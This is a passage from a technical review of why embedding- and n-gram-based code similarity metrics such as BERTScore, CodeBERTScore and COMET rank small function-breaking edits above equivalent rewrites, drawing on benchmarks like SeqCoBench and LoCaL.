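The summing function f has 22 tokens, and the mutant with `-=` in place of `+=` differs in one of them. Suppose the changed operator matches its nearest counterpart at 0.80 and each of the other 21 tokens matches at 0.99, slightly below 1 because the change also affects their context. These are illustrative values, not measurements. The average is

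(21 × 0.99 + 0.80) / 22 = 0.98.

Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.98. If the operator had a similarity of 0 to every token in the reference, the average would still be about 0.94. In a function of 200 tokens, the same change would lower the average by less than 0.001.

The closed form `return n * (n - 1) // 2` would need a score above 0.98 to rank above the mutant. Eleven of its 16 tokens also occur in the loop version. Even if all eleven matched at 0.99, the other five (`*`, `-`, `1`, `//` and `2`) would need an average similarity above 0.96 to equal the mutant's precision. The loop contains no multiplication, subtraction or division for the three operators to match.

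Because the score is an average over tokens, a wrong operator lowers it only slightly, even though that operator can change the program's output completely. A better encoder could lower the similarity of `+=` and `-=`, but that similarity would still be averaged with those of all the other tokens.

### What CodeBERTScore changes

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, kept the matching procedure and changed what goes into it.

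CodeBERTScore uses a separate encoder for each of Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. Each encoder is a copy of CodeBERT, a BERT-like network trained on code and English, that was trained for a further million steps on files from GitHub. The task was still to predict hidden tokens, so this further training did not involve running programs or comparing their outputs.

The network encodes the natural-language instruction together with each program, and then only the code tokens enter the metric's average. The instruction can therefore affect the score by changing the code's vectors, but no term in the formula measures whether the candidate follows the instruction. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, including the instruction raised Kendall's τ from 0.50 to 0.52.

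**Punctuation.** The metric also discards brackets, commas, dots, whitespace and other non-alphanumeric tokens, except arithmetic operators. The discarded tokens still influence their neighbours' vectors, because the network encodes the full text before they are removed. In f, this leaves at most 16 tokens. If `+=` counts as arithmetic, the similarities assumed above then average 0.978 instead of 0.981.

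Some discarded tokens determine what a program computes. `(a + b) * c` and `a + b * c` differ only in their brackets, so the remaining tokens are identical and in the same order. Taken literally, the rule also removes comparison operators such as `<` and `!=`. Whitespace matters too in Python. If `return total` moves four spaces right, into the loop, f returns 0 after the first pass and is wrong for every n above 1. Any difference in the score must come from the vectors of the neighbouring tokens that are kept.

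CodeBERTScore reports both F1 and F3. F3 combines precision (P) and recall (R) using METEOR's formula, 10PR / (9P + R), which gives most of the weight to recall. Zhou and colleagues used F1 to compare the metric with human preferences and F3 to compare it with test results. The choice matters when a candidate contains extra code. For example, with P = 0.80 and R = 0.98, F1 is 0.88 but F3 is 0.96. Extra code can be harmless, like `unused = 0`, or it can make the function return the wrong value, like `total = 0` on the line before `return total`.

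The network processes text in 12 layers, each of which produces its own vectors. For the tests on HumanEval, Zhou and colleagues used the vectors from layer 7 for Java, 9 for Python, 10 for C++ and 11 for JavaScript. They chose the layer, and whether to use F1 or F3, by how well the scores correlated with the labels on part of the data, and used cross-validation to keep tuning and testing separate. The encoder is trained without labels, but the choice of layer and F-score depends on them, although Zhou and colleagues describe the metric as completely unsupervised. An evaluator who has no test results cannot repeat the tuning and has to borrow settings from another dataset.

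Users of the software make several of these choices themselves. The official package page, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of Code BERT score*, lists the instruction and the idf weights as optional inputs. It recommends layers 5 to 10, but the paper used a layer outside that range for JavaScript. The name "CodeBERTScore" is also ambiguous, because *CodeExp* (2022) had already used it for a simpler metric, BERTScore with CodeBERT as its network.

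### The narrow range of scores

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore and CodeBERTScore values rarely fall in the lower part of that range. Zhou and colleagues scored random pairs of unrelated programs and found an average of 0.78 for Java and 0.76 for C++. A CodeBERTScore of 0.80 for two Java programs is therefore only slightly above the average for unrelated pairs. A BLEU score of 0.80 would mean that most of the text matches.

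*CodeScore* (2023), which introduces a metric trained on execution results, reports similarly compressed averages for model-written Python programs. It ran each program on an average of more than 100 tests.

| Test set | Average share of tests passed | Programs passing every test | Mean BERTScore | Mean CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS-Eval | 18% | 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| MBPP-Eval | 29% | 7.6% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
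| HE-Eval | 37% | 15.9% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

On APPS-Eval, the mean BERTScore was 0.86 even though only about one program in 900 was correct. From the first row to the last, the share of tests passed doubles, but the mean scores rise by only 0.04 and 0.05.

Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, found a similar pattern when comparing whole models on HumanEval. The two weakest models, CodeLLaMA-13B and WizardCoder-13B, solved about 2% of the problems and had mean BERTScores of 0.835 and 0.858. GPT-4 solved 66.5% and had a mean of 0.914. The mean also did not always rise with the share of problems solved. StarChat2 solved 36.6%, but its mean was only 0.570.

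To make the numbers easier to read, both metrics offer an optional rescaling:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the average for unrelated pairs. With b = 0.78, a score of 0.78 becomes 0, 0.85 becomes 0.32 and 0.98 becomes 0.91. For BERTScore, Zhang and colleagues computed b from a million random pairs of sentences for each language and network. In a worked example on PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the package page for that metric, rescaling turns an F1 of 0.959 into 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83 for English. That baseline may not suit code. Two unrelated Python functions share keywords and brackets, so they probably score higher than two random English sentences, and rescaling would not bring them down to 0.

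Rescaling stretches the scale without changing the order of the candidates, so a mutant that outscores a correct rewrite still does so afterwards. Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ also stay the same, but cut-offs and ratios of scores change. If equivalent pairs average 0.90 and non-equivalent pairs 0.80, the ratio is 1.13. After rescaling with b = 0.78, the averages are 0.55 and 0.09, and the ratio is 6. Readers who compare cut-offs or ratios need to know whether the evaluator rescaled the scores.

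### Soft matching on the designers' own examples

Zhou and colleagues say that CodeBERTScore can match tokens by their role in a program, even when the text differs. In their main example, the reference is a Java function that returns the position of an object in a list, or −1 if it is absent. One candidate keeps most of the reference's text but returns only true or false. The other returns the position but has a differently written loop. BLEU and CrystalBLEU score the true-or-false version higher, while CodeBERTScore scores the correct one higher.

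Another of their examples counts how often one string occurs in another, including overlaps. METEOR gives a higher score to a candidate that jumps past each match and so finds "aa" twice in "aaaa" instead of three times. CodeBERTScore gives a higher score to the correct candidate, which moves forward one character at a time. Zhou and colleagues selected these examples because CodeBERTScore succeeds on them and another metric fails. The examples therefore show that soft matching can rank an equivalent program first, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

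**Square roots.** The package page calls `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5` "functionally equivalent". As with the loop and the closed form, this claim needs a stated domain. It is nearly true for non-negative numbers, though rounding can change the last digit, but false for negative ones. At x = −4, `math.sqrt(x)` raises an error, while `x ** 0.5` returns a complex number close to 2i. A fuzzer that drew x evenly from −1,000 to 1,000 would find different outcomes on about half the inputs.

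Zhou and colleagues' heatmap for this pair shows the pieces of `sqrt` matching the pieces of `0.5`, which they attribute to a square root being the 0.5th power. The match is weak evidence that the network represents that fact, because every token gets a nearest counterpart by construction, and the exponent is one of the few things left to match once `x` and the punctuation are set aside. A stronger test, which the heatmap doesn't include, would also score `math.sqrt(x)` against `x ** 0.4`. If the vectors capture the arithmetic, the score should drop clearly.

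The other heatmap compares `os.rmdir(folder)` with `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, and its caption describes the pairs shown as achieving the same goal. According to a Real Python tutorial, `os.rmdir` deletes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise raises an error. `shutil.rmtree` deletes the folder and everything in it, so the two calls have the same effect only on empty folders. Replacing `shutil.rmtree` with `os.rmdir` leaves non-empty folders undeleted, and the reverse replacement can delete files that the original program would have kept.

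The same pair appears in Zhou and colleagues' robustness check, where the reference is `shutil.rmtree(folder)`. CodeBERTScore ranks `os.rmdir(folder)` first, `os.rmdir(f)` second and the bare expression `(folder)` last. chrF puts `(folder)` ahead of `os.rmdir(f)` because it shares a longer run of characters with the reference. CodeBERTScore's order is more sensible for a programmer looking for something to edit, since its top two choices both call a function that deletes folders. But none of the three candidates is equivalent to the reference. `rmdir` and `rmtree` have high similarity because they share a topic, and an equivalence check has to distinguish related functions that behave differently.

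### COMET

COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) predicts how a person would rate a translation. It takes the source sentence, the candidate translation and a reference translation. A multilingual encoder turns these texts into vectors, and a *regressor*, a small network, turns the vectors into a score.

The encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, produces vectors for the tokens of each text. COMET mixes the vectors from different layers, using weights that it learns in training, and then averages over the tokens. Each text ends up as a single vector: s for the source, h for the candidate and r for the reference. The regressor receives

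[h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and |h − r| is the list of absolute differences. Training adjusts the system to reduce the squared error between its output and human quality scores. One version learned from 173,000 translations and the amount of editing each had needed, and another from 12,000 customer-support messages in which annotators had marked errors. Rei and colleagues also trained a version that ranks translations by their distance from the source and the reference, without a regressor.

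Averaging dilutes the effect of a changed operator here too. If only the operator's vector changes, by an amount d, the average vector for the 22 tokens of f changes by d/22. The regressor could learn to react strongly to a small change in a particular direction, but only from examples in which such changes affected the rating. It was trained on translations, which include no programs that fail because of one operator.

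COMET also has no fixed score for an exact copy. When the candidate and the reference are the same, |h − r| is 0, but the output still depends on h and s. Exact copies of two different programs can therefore get different COMET scores, whereas BERTScore gives both a 1.

COMET loses most of what made it accurate for translation when it is applied to code. It is trained on people's ratings of human language, and Rei and colleagues note that such ratings capture much more than similarity of meaning. The other qualities they capture are useful for judging translations but irrelevant to whether two programs return the same output. COMET's encoder was also not intended for code. The documentation for the *COMET* software from Unbabel, the company that developed the metric, lists about a hundred languages, all of them human, and warns that results for other languages are "unreliable".

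Another problem is that a pair of programs has no equivalent of the source text. Unbabel says that the source helps COMET find errors that a comparison with the reference misses. Rei and colleagues tested this by training the ranking version of COMET with and without the source. Including it raised the correlation with human judgements by 0.02 to 0.05 for translations out of English and by 0.11 to 0.16 for translations into English. Part of the larger gain arose because the version without the source had no English in its training data.

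A study that scores code with the standard COMET model must supply something in place of the source text, and that choice changes the regressor's input.

| Text supplied as the source | What h ⊙ s and \|h − s\| then compare |
|---|---|
| The task description | A program with an English instruction |
| The original program, when the task is to translate code | Two programs in different programming languages |
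| A copy of the reference | The same vectors as h ⊙ r and \|h − r\| |
| Nothing | A program with the vector of an empty text |

The closest parallel to COMET's source sentence is the original program, which exists only when the task is to translate code. Evaluations of code have tended to treat COMET as a metric that takes two texts. *CodeScore* lists only the reference as COMET's input, and Maveli and colleagues write that COMET encodes the generated and reference code, without mentioning a source.

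The scale of COMET scores depends on the model version. Since 2022, Unbabel has trained its models to give scores between 0 and 1, where 0 means no better than chance. Earlier models have no fixed limits, and Unbabel says that their raw scores can rank translations but have no direct interpretation. *CodeScore* reports mean COMET scores of 0.02, −0.50 and 0.09 on its three test sets. The lowest is for MBPP-Eval, where programs passed a larger share of their tests than on APPS-Eval. A COMET score for code therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which model the study used and what text it used as the source.

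## Tests on small edits that keep or change a program's function

For the summing function f, most metrics score a copy with a flipped operator higher than a copy with renamed variables or a rewritten loop. One function may not be representative, but several research groups have tested whether metrics generally rank broken copies above working ones by making both kinds of edit to hundreds of programs.

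### How SeqCoBench pairs programs

Maveli and colleagues built SeqCoBench from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each pair in SeqCoBench contains an original solution and either an edited copy of it or a different program. They scored the metrics on the test set, which has 4,415 pairs made from 341 original functions.

| Change to the original | Example | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Function-preserving** | | **1,860** |
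| Rename a variable | `total` becomes `VAR_0` | 916 |
| Insert dead code | a `while False:` block | 320 |
| Convert a loop | `for` becomes `while` | 313 |
| Swap operands | `a > b` becomes `b < a` | 311 |
| **Function-altering** | | **2,555** |
| Flip an arithmetic operator | `+` becomes `-` | 420 |
| Flip a comparison | `==` becomes `!=` | 282 |
| Flip a truth value | `True` becomes `False` | 80 |
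| Exchange `and` and `or` | `and` becomes `or` | 57 |
| Exchange `is` and `is not` | `is` becomes `is not` | 11 |
| Use an unrelated program | another MBPP solution | 1,705 |

The renaming edit replaces the name of the function's most common variable with a generic label, a name suggested by CodeBERT, or a random string. Each small edit that alters the program's behavior changes only the first matching operator or truth value. Maveli and colleagues made the unrelated pairs by matching each original function with five others chosen at random.

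SeqCoBench's edits that preserve a program's function are designed to change as many tokens as possible where appropriate, and its small edits that alter the function are designed to change as few as possible. A metric that mostly counts changed tokens will therefore do badly. This makes SeqCoBench a good test of whether a high score implies equivalence. It cannot be used to estimate how often a metric is wrong in ordinary use, where broken programs may also look very different from the reference.

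### Average precision

Maveli and colleagues measured each metric by its *average precision* (AP). To compute it, sort all the pairs from the highest score to the lowest and go down the list. At each equivalent pair, note the precision, which is the share of pairs so far that are equivalent. AP is the average of these precisions. The paper writes it as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

where Pₙ is the precision at the nth cut-off and Rₙ is the recall, the share of all equivalent pairs that score at or above that cut-off.

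For example, BLEU scores four of the edited versions of f at 0.87 for the operator swap, 0.82 for the unused line, 0.50 for the renaming and 0.45 for the loop rewrite. Only the operator swap is not equivalent to f. The equivalent versions rank second, third and fourth, with precisions of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so AP is 0.64. This is the worst possible order, and AP is still that high because three of the four versions are equivalent. An AP value therefore means little unless the proportion of equivalent pairs is also known.

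On the SeqCoBench test set, with AP multiplied by 100, the similarity metrics scored as follows.

| Metric | AP |
|---|---|
| chrF | 55.3 |
| BERTScore | 54.9 |
| COMET | 52.4 |
| METEOR | 52.1 |
| ROUGE-1 | 50.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | 50.7 |
| CodeBLEU | 50.7 |
| ROUGE-L | 48.5 |
| BLEU | 48.5 |
| CrystalBLEU | 48.4 |
| CodeBERTScore | 47.5 |

A perfect metric would score 100. A random order would score about 42.1 on average, because 1,860 of the 4,415 pairs are equivalent. All eleven metrics score higher than that, but this alone doesn't show that they detect equivalence, even weakly.

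### Why scores near 50 are worse than they look

Only 850 of the 2,555 altering pairs are small edits. The rest are unrelated programs, which even a crude metric can detect. A metric can therefore beat chance by ranking the unrelated programs lowest, even if it gets all the small edits wrong.

Suppose a metric ranks all 850 small altering edits first, then the 1,860 equivalent pairs, then the 1,705 unrelated pairs. The kth equivalent pair is then at position 850 + k, where the precision is k/(850 + k). Averaging over the equivalent pairs gives

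AP = (1/1,860) × Σ k/(850 + k) ≈ 1 − (850/1,860) × ln(2,710/850) = 0.47,

with k running from 1 to 1,860. This metric scores 47 although it prefers every broken copy to every working one. The same method gives reference points for other orders. Maveli and colleagues do not report these figures, which follow from their pair counts.

| Order of the pairs | AP |
|---|---|
| All altering pairs above all equivalent pairs | 24.9 |
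| Random | 42.1 |
| Small altering edits, then equivalent pairs, then unrelated programs | 47.0 |
| Equivalent pairs and small altering edits mixed at random, then unrelated programs | 68.6 |
| All equivalent pairs first | 100 |

A metric that identified unrelated programs but did no better than chance on small edits would score about 69. The eleven metrics score between 47.5 and 55.3, all closer to the score for ranking every small function-changing edit first.

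AP alone doesn't prove that the metrics rank the pairs this way, because a metric could also fall below 69 by ranking some unrelated programs above heavily edited equivalent ones. The score distributions suggest that the small edits are a large part of the problem. Maveli and colleagues plotted the scores for each label and found peaks above 0.9 for the altering pairs. They write that, across the metrics, altering pairs often scored higher than preserving pairs.

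The task itself is not impossible, since GPT-4o-mini reached 83.7 when asked directly whether the two programs were equivalent.

The differences between metrics are harder to interpret, because the 4,415 pairs come from only 341 functions and the paper gives no margins of error. A gap of two or three points may not mean much. BERTScore (54.9) leads CodeBERTScore (47.5) by more than that, even though BERTScore was not adapted to code. Maveli and colleagues suggest that CodeBERT, the network behind CodeBERTScore, relies heavily on the names of variables and functions, so renaming disturbs it. CodeBERTScore is nevertheless among the strongest metrics in their separate comparison with HumanEval test results, so a metric's rank on one kind of pair does not reliably predict its rank on another.

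### Scores for each type of edit

Maveli and colleagues also score each metric on each type of edit, using the *area under the recall curve*. The definition of this score does not support treating higher values as better, even though the figures look like success rates.

All pairs of one edit type have the same label, so the recall at a cut-off is the share of those pairs that score at or above it. The area under the recall curve, from the lowest observed score to the highest, is roughly the mean score minus the lowest score. For example, the area is 0.05, or 5 on the paper's scale, if a metric's scores are spread evenly between 0.90 and 1.00, and 50 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. BERTScore's scores rarely fall below about 0.7, yet its area is at most 13.4 for every edit type with more than one test pair, which is far too low for the cut-offs to have started at 0.

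The area therefore depends on how widely a metric's scores vary and does not show whether the metric separates equivalent pairs from the rest. BLEU's area is 6.3 for unrelated programs and 14.5 for changing `*` to `/`. If these figures were success rates, BLEU would detect a changed multiplication sign more easily than a completely different program. The change from `is not` to `is` has only one test pair, and every metric gets exactly 50.00 on it.

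Maveli and colleagues conclude from the areas that edits that alter a program's function are generally harder for the metrics than edits that preserve it, and that changing `is` to `is not` is the hardest of all. This ranking is unreliable because `is` to `is not` has only ten test pairs, and its low area may mean only that those pairs got similar scores.

The areas help to explain BLEU's average precision (AP). The mean BLEU score of the 1,705 unrelated pairs is only about 0.06 above their lowest score, which is probably close to 0. Few unrelated programs can therefore rank above an edited copy of the original, so the small altering edits must account for most of BLEU's errors. Its AP of 48.5 is close to the 47.0 of a metric that gets all of these edits wrong. For BERTScore, the area for each type of small altering edit with more than one test pair is about 1 or less, so it gives almost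 the same score to every copy with the same type of edit, whatever the rest of the function looks like.

### The same kinds of edit on model-written programs

SeqCoBench compares each program with an edited copy of itself, whereas evaluators usually compare a reference with a program that a model wrote separately. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this more common case in *CodeScore-R*. They had ChatGPT write solutions to the HumanEval problems in Python and Java, and translate 200 programs from each language into the other. They then edited ChatGPT's programs, kept the references' behaviour unchanged, and scored each edited program against its reference.

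The study used three kinds of edit. The first replaced every name the programmer had chosen. The second rewrote the code in equivalent ways, such as converting loops, swapping the branches of a condition or replacing `a += b` with `a = a + b`. The third changed operators so that the program would compute something else. The table gives the mean scores for translation from Java to Python, where 86.5% of ChatGPT's programs passed their tests before any edit.

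| Metric | Unedited | Renamed | Equivalent rewrite | Changed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.670 | 0.194 | 0.617 | 0.607 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.891 | 0.740 | 0.481 | 0.873 |
| chrF | 0.795 | 0.356 | 0.725 | 0.786 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.656 | 0.410 | 0.622 | 0.621 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.853 | 0.555 | 0.658 | 0.851 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.966 | 0.803 | 0.947 | 0.960 |

Four of the six metrics give a higher mean score to programs with changed operators than to equivalent rewrites, and the other two barely distinguish them. Across the four tasks, programs with changed operators score higher in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Renaming lowers the scores most in nearly every case.

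The last two columns are the safest to compare with each other. Yang and colleagues standardised the names in both programs before making these two kinds of edit in their main experiments, and seem to have done the same for these averages. This would explain why edited programs score slightly higher than unedited ones on some tasks.

CodeBERTScore falls from 0.966 to 0.803 after renaming, which fits the suggestion that its network depends on names. The tree and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU behave as their design implies. In the Java-to-Python task, renaming changes the tree match only from 0.565 to 0.569 and the data-flow match from 0.694 to 0.670. Changing operators also has little effect, lowering the tree match to 0.555 and the data-flow match to 0.693.

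Yang and colleagues also give a one-line example, using CodeBERTScore to compare `a = a + b` with `a = a - b`. The similarities of the five tokens are 0.995, 0.986, 0.990, 0.730 and 0.998. The operator has the lowest value, so the network detects the change, but averaging the five values gives a score of 0.94.

They report robustness mainly as a *mean absolute error*, the average gap between a metric's score and a label of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. After they changed operators in all the passing Java-to-Python translations, CodeBERTScore's error was 0.961 and BLEU's was 0.607. When every label is 0, the error is the metric's mean score. BLEU's error is lower only because it gives lower scores than CodeBERTScore in general, including to correct translations.

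Adding an unused line to f lowered CodeBLEU's tree match, and a larger test found a similar effect. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) used CodeBLEU's tree and data-flow scores to measure how much several kinds of edit changed the code. Most edits scored high, which the paper takes as a sign that they largely preserved the code's semantics and structure. Inserting dead code gave comparatively low scores. Because dead code doesn't change what a program does, a researcher who used the scores this way would distrust one of the safest edits in the set.

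### Whether the labels are right

SeqCoBench labels each pair of programs by the type of edit, so some labels could be wrong. Flipping `True` to `False` is meant to change a program's function, but it has no effect if the program overwrites the value before reading it. Converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop is meant to keep the function, but it can create an endless loop if the original contains `continue` and the new counter goes up only at the end of the loop's body. Maveli and colleagues chose MBPP partly because its tests could help check the edits, but they say they did not check whether the edited programs compile.

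Results from a newer benchmark, *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026), suggest that such errors are rare for operator changes. Kapoor and Khan had language models write broken versions of Python functions and ran every version against tests. In early trials, which didn't restrict how a model broke the function, 127 of 400 supposedly broken programs passed all their tests. When they limited a newer model to one targeted edit, such as a wrong operator or an off-by-one error, only 3 of 4,112 passed. SeqCoBench picks its operators automatically, so its error rate may be higher, but errors would have to be very common to explain why the metrics score so far below 69.

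The benchmark is also limited to Python, and its edited programs average about nine lines, so a flipped operator probably lowers most scores more than it would in longer code. Each edited copy has only one kind of edit. Because the edits that preserve function tend to change more text than those that alter it, the results cannot show how a metric would rank two edits of the same size.

### Edits checked by running the programs

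Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, ran tests after each edit, which removed much of the doubt about whether pairs were labelled correctly. They started with solutions to APPS problems that passed the problems' tests. In one set of 561 pairs, the edits changed names or formatting or added dead code, and the edited programs still passed. In another 561, the edits changed an operator or control structure, and the tests confirmed that the programs' behaviour had changed. A third set paired correct solutions to different problems.

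For code, they report results for neural networks that turn each whole program into one vector. They report BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore only for English sentences. The table gives the mean similarity for each set of pairs. The last network in the table is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

| Network and measure | Preserving edit | Altering edit | Different problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, cosine | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.966 |
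| CodeBERT, Euclidean | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.331 |
| GraphCodeBERT, cosine | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.765 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Euclidean | 0.531 | 0.615 | 0.212 |
| OpenAI embedding | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.22 |

In every row, edited programs that no longer work the same way score higher on average than those that do. The networks do distinguish edited copies from solutions to different problems, the same pattern as in SeqCoBench.

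Nikiema and colleagues conclude that the main problem with code embeddings is the use of cosine similarity to compare them. They report that Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, improves CodeBERT's detection of differences by 24 to 66%. These percentages measure how much the scores of the two non-equivalent sets fall when Euclidean distance replaces cosine. The score for altering edits falls by 24%, from 0.999 to 0.758, but the score for preserving edits falls by 31%, from 0.998 to 0.688. Euclidean distance therefore distinguishes unrelated programs much more clearly, but it makes small edits that alter function score even higher than those that preserve it. The same happens with GraphCodeBERT.

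According to the paper's abstract, some embedding methods wrongly identified opposites as similar up to 99.9% of the time. This figure matches CodeBERT's mean similarity of 0.999 for edits that change a program's function, but a mean score is not a share of pairs, and the results tables don't report how many pairs were misidentified. The tree-comparison results also look odd, with a similarity of 0.22 for function-changing edits and 0.99 for pairs of solutions that differ greatly in complexity. Changing one operator leaves most of a syntax tree intact, so the figures would make more sense if the two table entries had been swapped by mistake.

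Automatic edits may differ from the mistakes and repairs that programmers make. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared vulnerable functions with their patched versions. The patches are real edits meant to change what a program does on some inputs. Similarities were typically between 0.97 and 0.99, with means of 0.9988 for CodeBERT and 0.9970 for GraphCodeBERT, so the networks gave nearly the maximum score to changes that matter for security. Whether function-preserving edits would score higher is unknown, because there is no matching set of them.

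### Newer embedding models

CodeBERT dates from 2020, and a better network might detect what it misses. Kapoor and Khan tested 23 embedding set-ups, including recent models from Google, OpenAI and Mistral, on 939 Python tasks. Each task has an English description, one correct function and up to four broken copies, each with a single targeted edit. All 3,755 broken copies fail at least one test. The models rank the functions by their similarity to the description. This tests whether the vectors carry information about small changes in function, although it isn't a reference-based comparison because each function is compared with a description instead of a second program.

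The experiment varied the number of broken copies of the correct function in the pool. The table gives the share of tasks in which the top-ranked function passed the tests. The last column shows what a model would score if it always found the right group of near-identical functions and then guessed among them.

| Broken copies in the pool | Gemini Embedding 2 | Guessing within the group |
|---|---|---|
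| 0 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 67.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 33.1% | about 20% |

With no broken copies in the pool, the model almost always found the right function. Adding one broken copy made it fail on about a third of the tasks. Across all 23 set-ups, a broken copy scored at least as high as the correct function in 44.3% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. This rate varied little with the type of edit, from 39.3% for a removed edge-case check to 48.0% for a wrong comparison, and almost not at all with the number of characters changed.

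These models do slightly better than guessing, while the metrics on SeqCoBench do worse. The tests' different designs probably explain much of this. In Kapoor and Khan's test, the correct function is unedited, so a model only has to detect what is wrong with the copy. In SeqCoBench, the equivalent program has also changed, often by more than the broken one, and a metric has to classify the larger change as harmless.

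Newer models also differ in which function-preserving edits affect them most. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied such edits to programs from HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval, and measured how far each edit moved the vectors of 14 embedding models. Models that were about equally good at finding related code could respond very differently to the same edit. An evaluator therefore cannot infer an embedding-based metric's tolerance of renaming or restructuring from how well its underlying model performs on code search. The experiment included no function-altering edits, so a model whose vectors barely move may distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones, or it may be equally insensitive to a flipped operator.

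## Tests on solutions to the same problem and on similar-looking wrong programs

In most of the edit experiments, the equivalent program was a changed copy of the reference. Two programmers who solve the same problem separately often write programs that differ much more, as the summing loop f and its closed form do. Programming contests supply many such programs. The contest site runs every submission on its tests and labels it accepted or rejected.

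### Accepted solutions as equivalent programs

Eghbali and Pradel used contest solutions to validate their metric in *CrystalBLEU* (2022). They counted accepted solutions to the same problem as equivalent and solutions to different problems as non-equivalent. The solutions came from ShareCode, an online contest platform, and include 6,958 Java and C++ programs for 278 problems. The scripts in the *CrystalBLEU* repository also use CONCODE and BigCloneBench, a collection of code clones.

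To compare metrics, they defined *distinguishability*:

distinguishability = (mean score on equivalent pairs) / (mean score on non-equivalent pairs).

If a metric averages 0.6 on equivalent pairs and 0.2 on non-equivalent ones, its distinguishability is 3. A value of 1 means the two averages are the same, and a value below 1 means non-equivalent pairs score higher on average.

Zhou and colleagues, who designed CodeBERTScore, repeated the test on 1,000 random pairs of each kind in each language.

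| Language of the programs | CodeBERTScore | CrystalBLEU | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 9.56 | 5.96 | 2.36 | 1.44 |
| C++ | 9.13 | 6.94 | 2.51 | 1.42 |

CrystalBLEU's ratio in Java is about 2.5 times BLEU's and 4 times CodeBLEU's. This fits the abstract of *CrystalBLEU*, which reports that the metric separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as BLEU and a BLEU variant for code.

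The equivalent pairs in this test are realistic because different people wrote the two programs, but the non-equivalent pairs are easy to tell apart. Suppose one contest problem is to sum the numbers below n and another is to check whether a string is a palindrome. The loop and the closed form are an equivalent pair, and the loop and a palindrome checker are a non-equivalent pair. The mutant with `total -= i` is in neither group because the site would reject it. A metric can therefore get a high ratio by matching programs that deal with the same task, even if it can't detect whether either program is wrong.

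### How to raise the ratio without improving the metric

Zhou and colleagues object to distinguishability even though their own metric, CodeBERTScore, has the highest value. They increased its distinguishability to 120,000 by raising every score to the same power.

If equivalent pairs all score 0.8 and non-equivalent pairs all score 0.4, the ratio is 2. Squaring the scores gives 0.64 and 0.16, a ratio of 4, and raising them to the tenth power gives a ratio of 1,024. When every pair in a group has the same score, a power of k turns a ratio of r into r^k, so a power just above 5 would turn 9.56 into 120,000. Raising positive scores to a power does not change their order or add any information about the programs.

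Subtracting a constant from every score has a similar effect. Dristi and Dwyer found that raw CodeBERTScores averaged 0.89 for equivalent Python programs and 0.71 for unrelated ones.

| Subtracted from every score | Equivalent pairs | Unrelated pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 19 |

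The difference between the two groups is 0.18 in every row. The ratio grows only because the denominator approaches zero.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare metrics by how they rank examples, not by the size of their scores. One way to measure ranking is the share of comparisons in which an equivalent pair scores higher than a non-equivalent one. Raising the scores to a power or adjusting them against a baseline would not change this share.

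### Why one metric has ratios of 9.56 and 1.25

The two published ratios of CodeBERTScore's average for equivalent pairs to its average for unrelated pairs are 9.56 on Java programs from ShareCode and 1.25 on the Python programs that Dristi and Dwyer used. The differences in language and data are not enough to explain this gap. Raw scores cannot exceed 1, and Zhou and colleagues found that random pairs of unrelated Java programs average 0.78, so even a perfect score for every equivalent pair would give a ratio of only 1/0.78, or 1.28. A raw ratio of 9.56 would require unrelated programs to average 0.105 or less.

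Rescaling can account for the gap. BERTScore's optional rescaling subtracts a baseline b from each score and divides by a constant. The constant cancels out in a ratio, so only the subtraction changes it. With b = 0.78, equivalent pairs averaging 0.95 and unrelated pairs averaging 0.798 would give a ratio of about 9.4, close to the published figure. Subtracting 0.689 from both of Dristi and Dwyer's means would raise their ratio from 1.25 to about 9.6.

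Zhou and colleagues do not state that they rescaled the scores for this test, so this is an inference. There is more support for the other half of the explanation, that Dristi and Dwyer used raw scores. Their means of 0.89 and 0.71 look like raw scores, and the basic call in the CodeBERTScore package's instructions, as reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, does not turn on rescaling.

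If the 9.56 does come from rescaled scores, its lead over CrystalBLEU's 5.96 means little. It would also be sensitive to small changes in the average score of unrelated pairs. In the example with b = 0.78, the ratio would be 17 if that average were 0.79 instead of 0.798, and 5.7 if it were 0.81.

### How Dristi and Dwyer built LoCaL

The ShareCode test has no wrong programs that closely resemble the reference. Dristi and Dwyer built LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), a set of 3,117 pairs of Python programs, to supply them. They started from all 164 HumanEval problems and 100 problems each from MBPP, APPS and PIE, a benchmark that pairs slow programs with faster equivalents. From the larger benchmarks they took the longest programs, which have more places to make changes.

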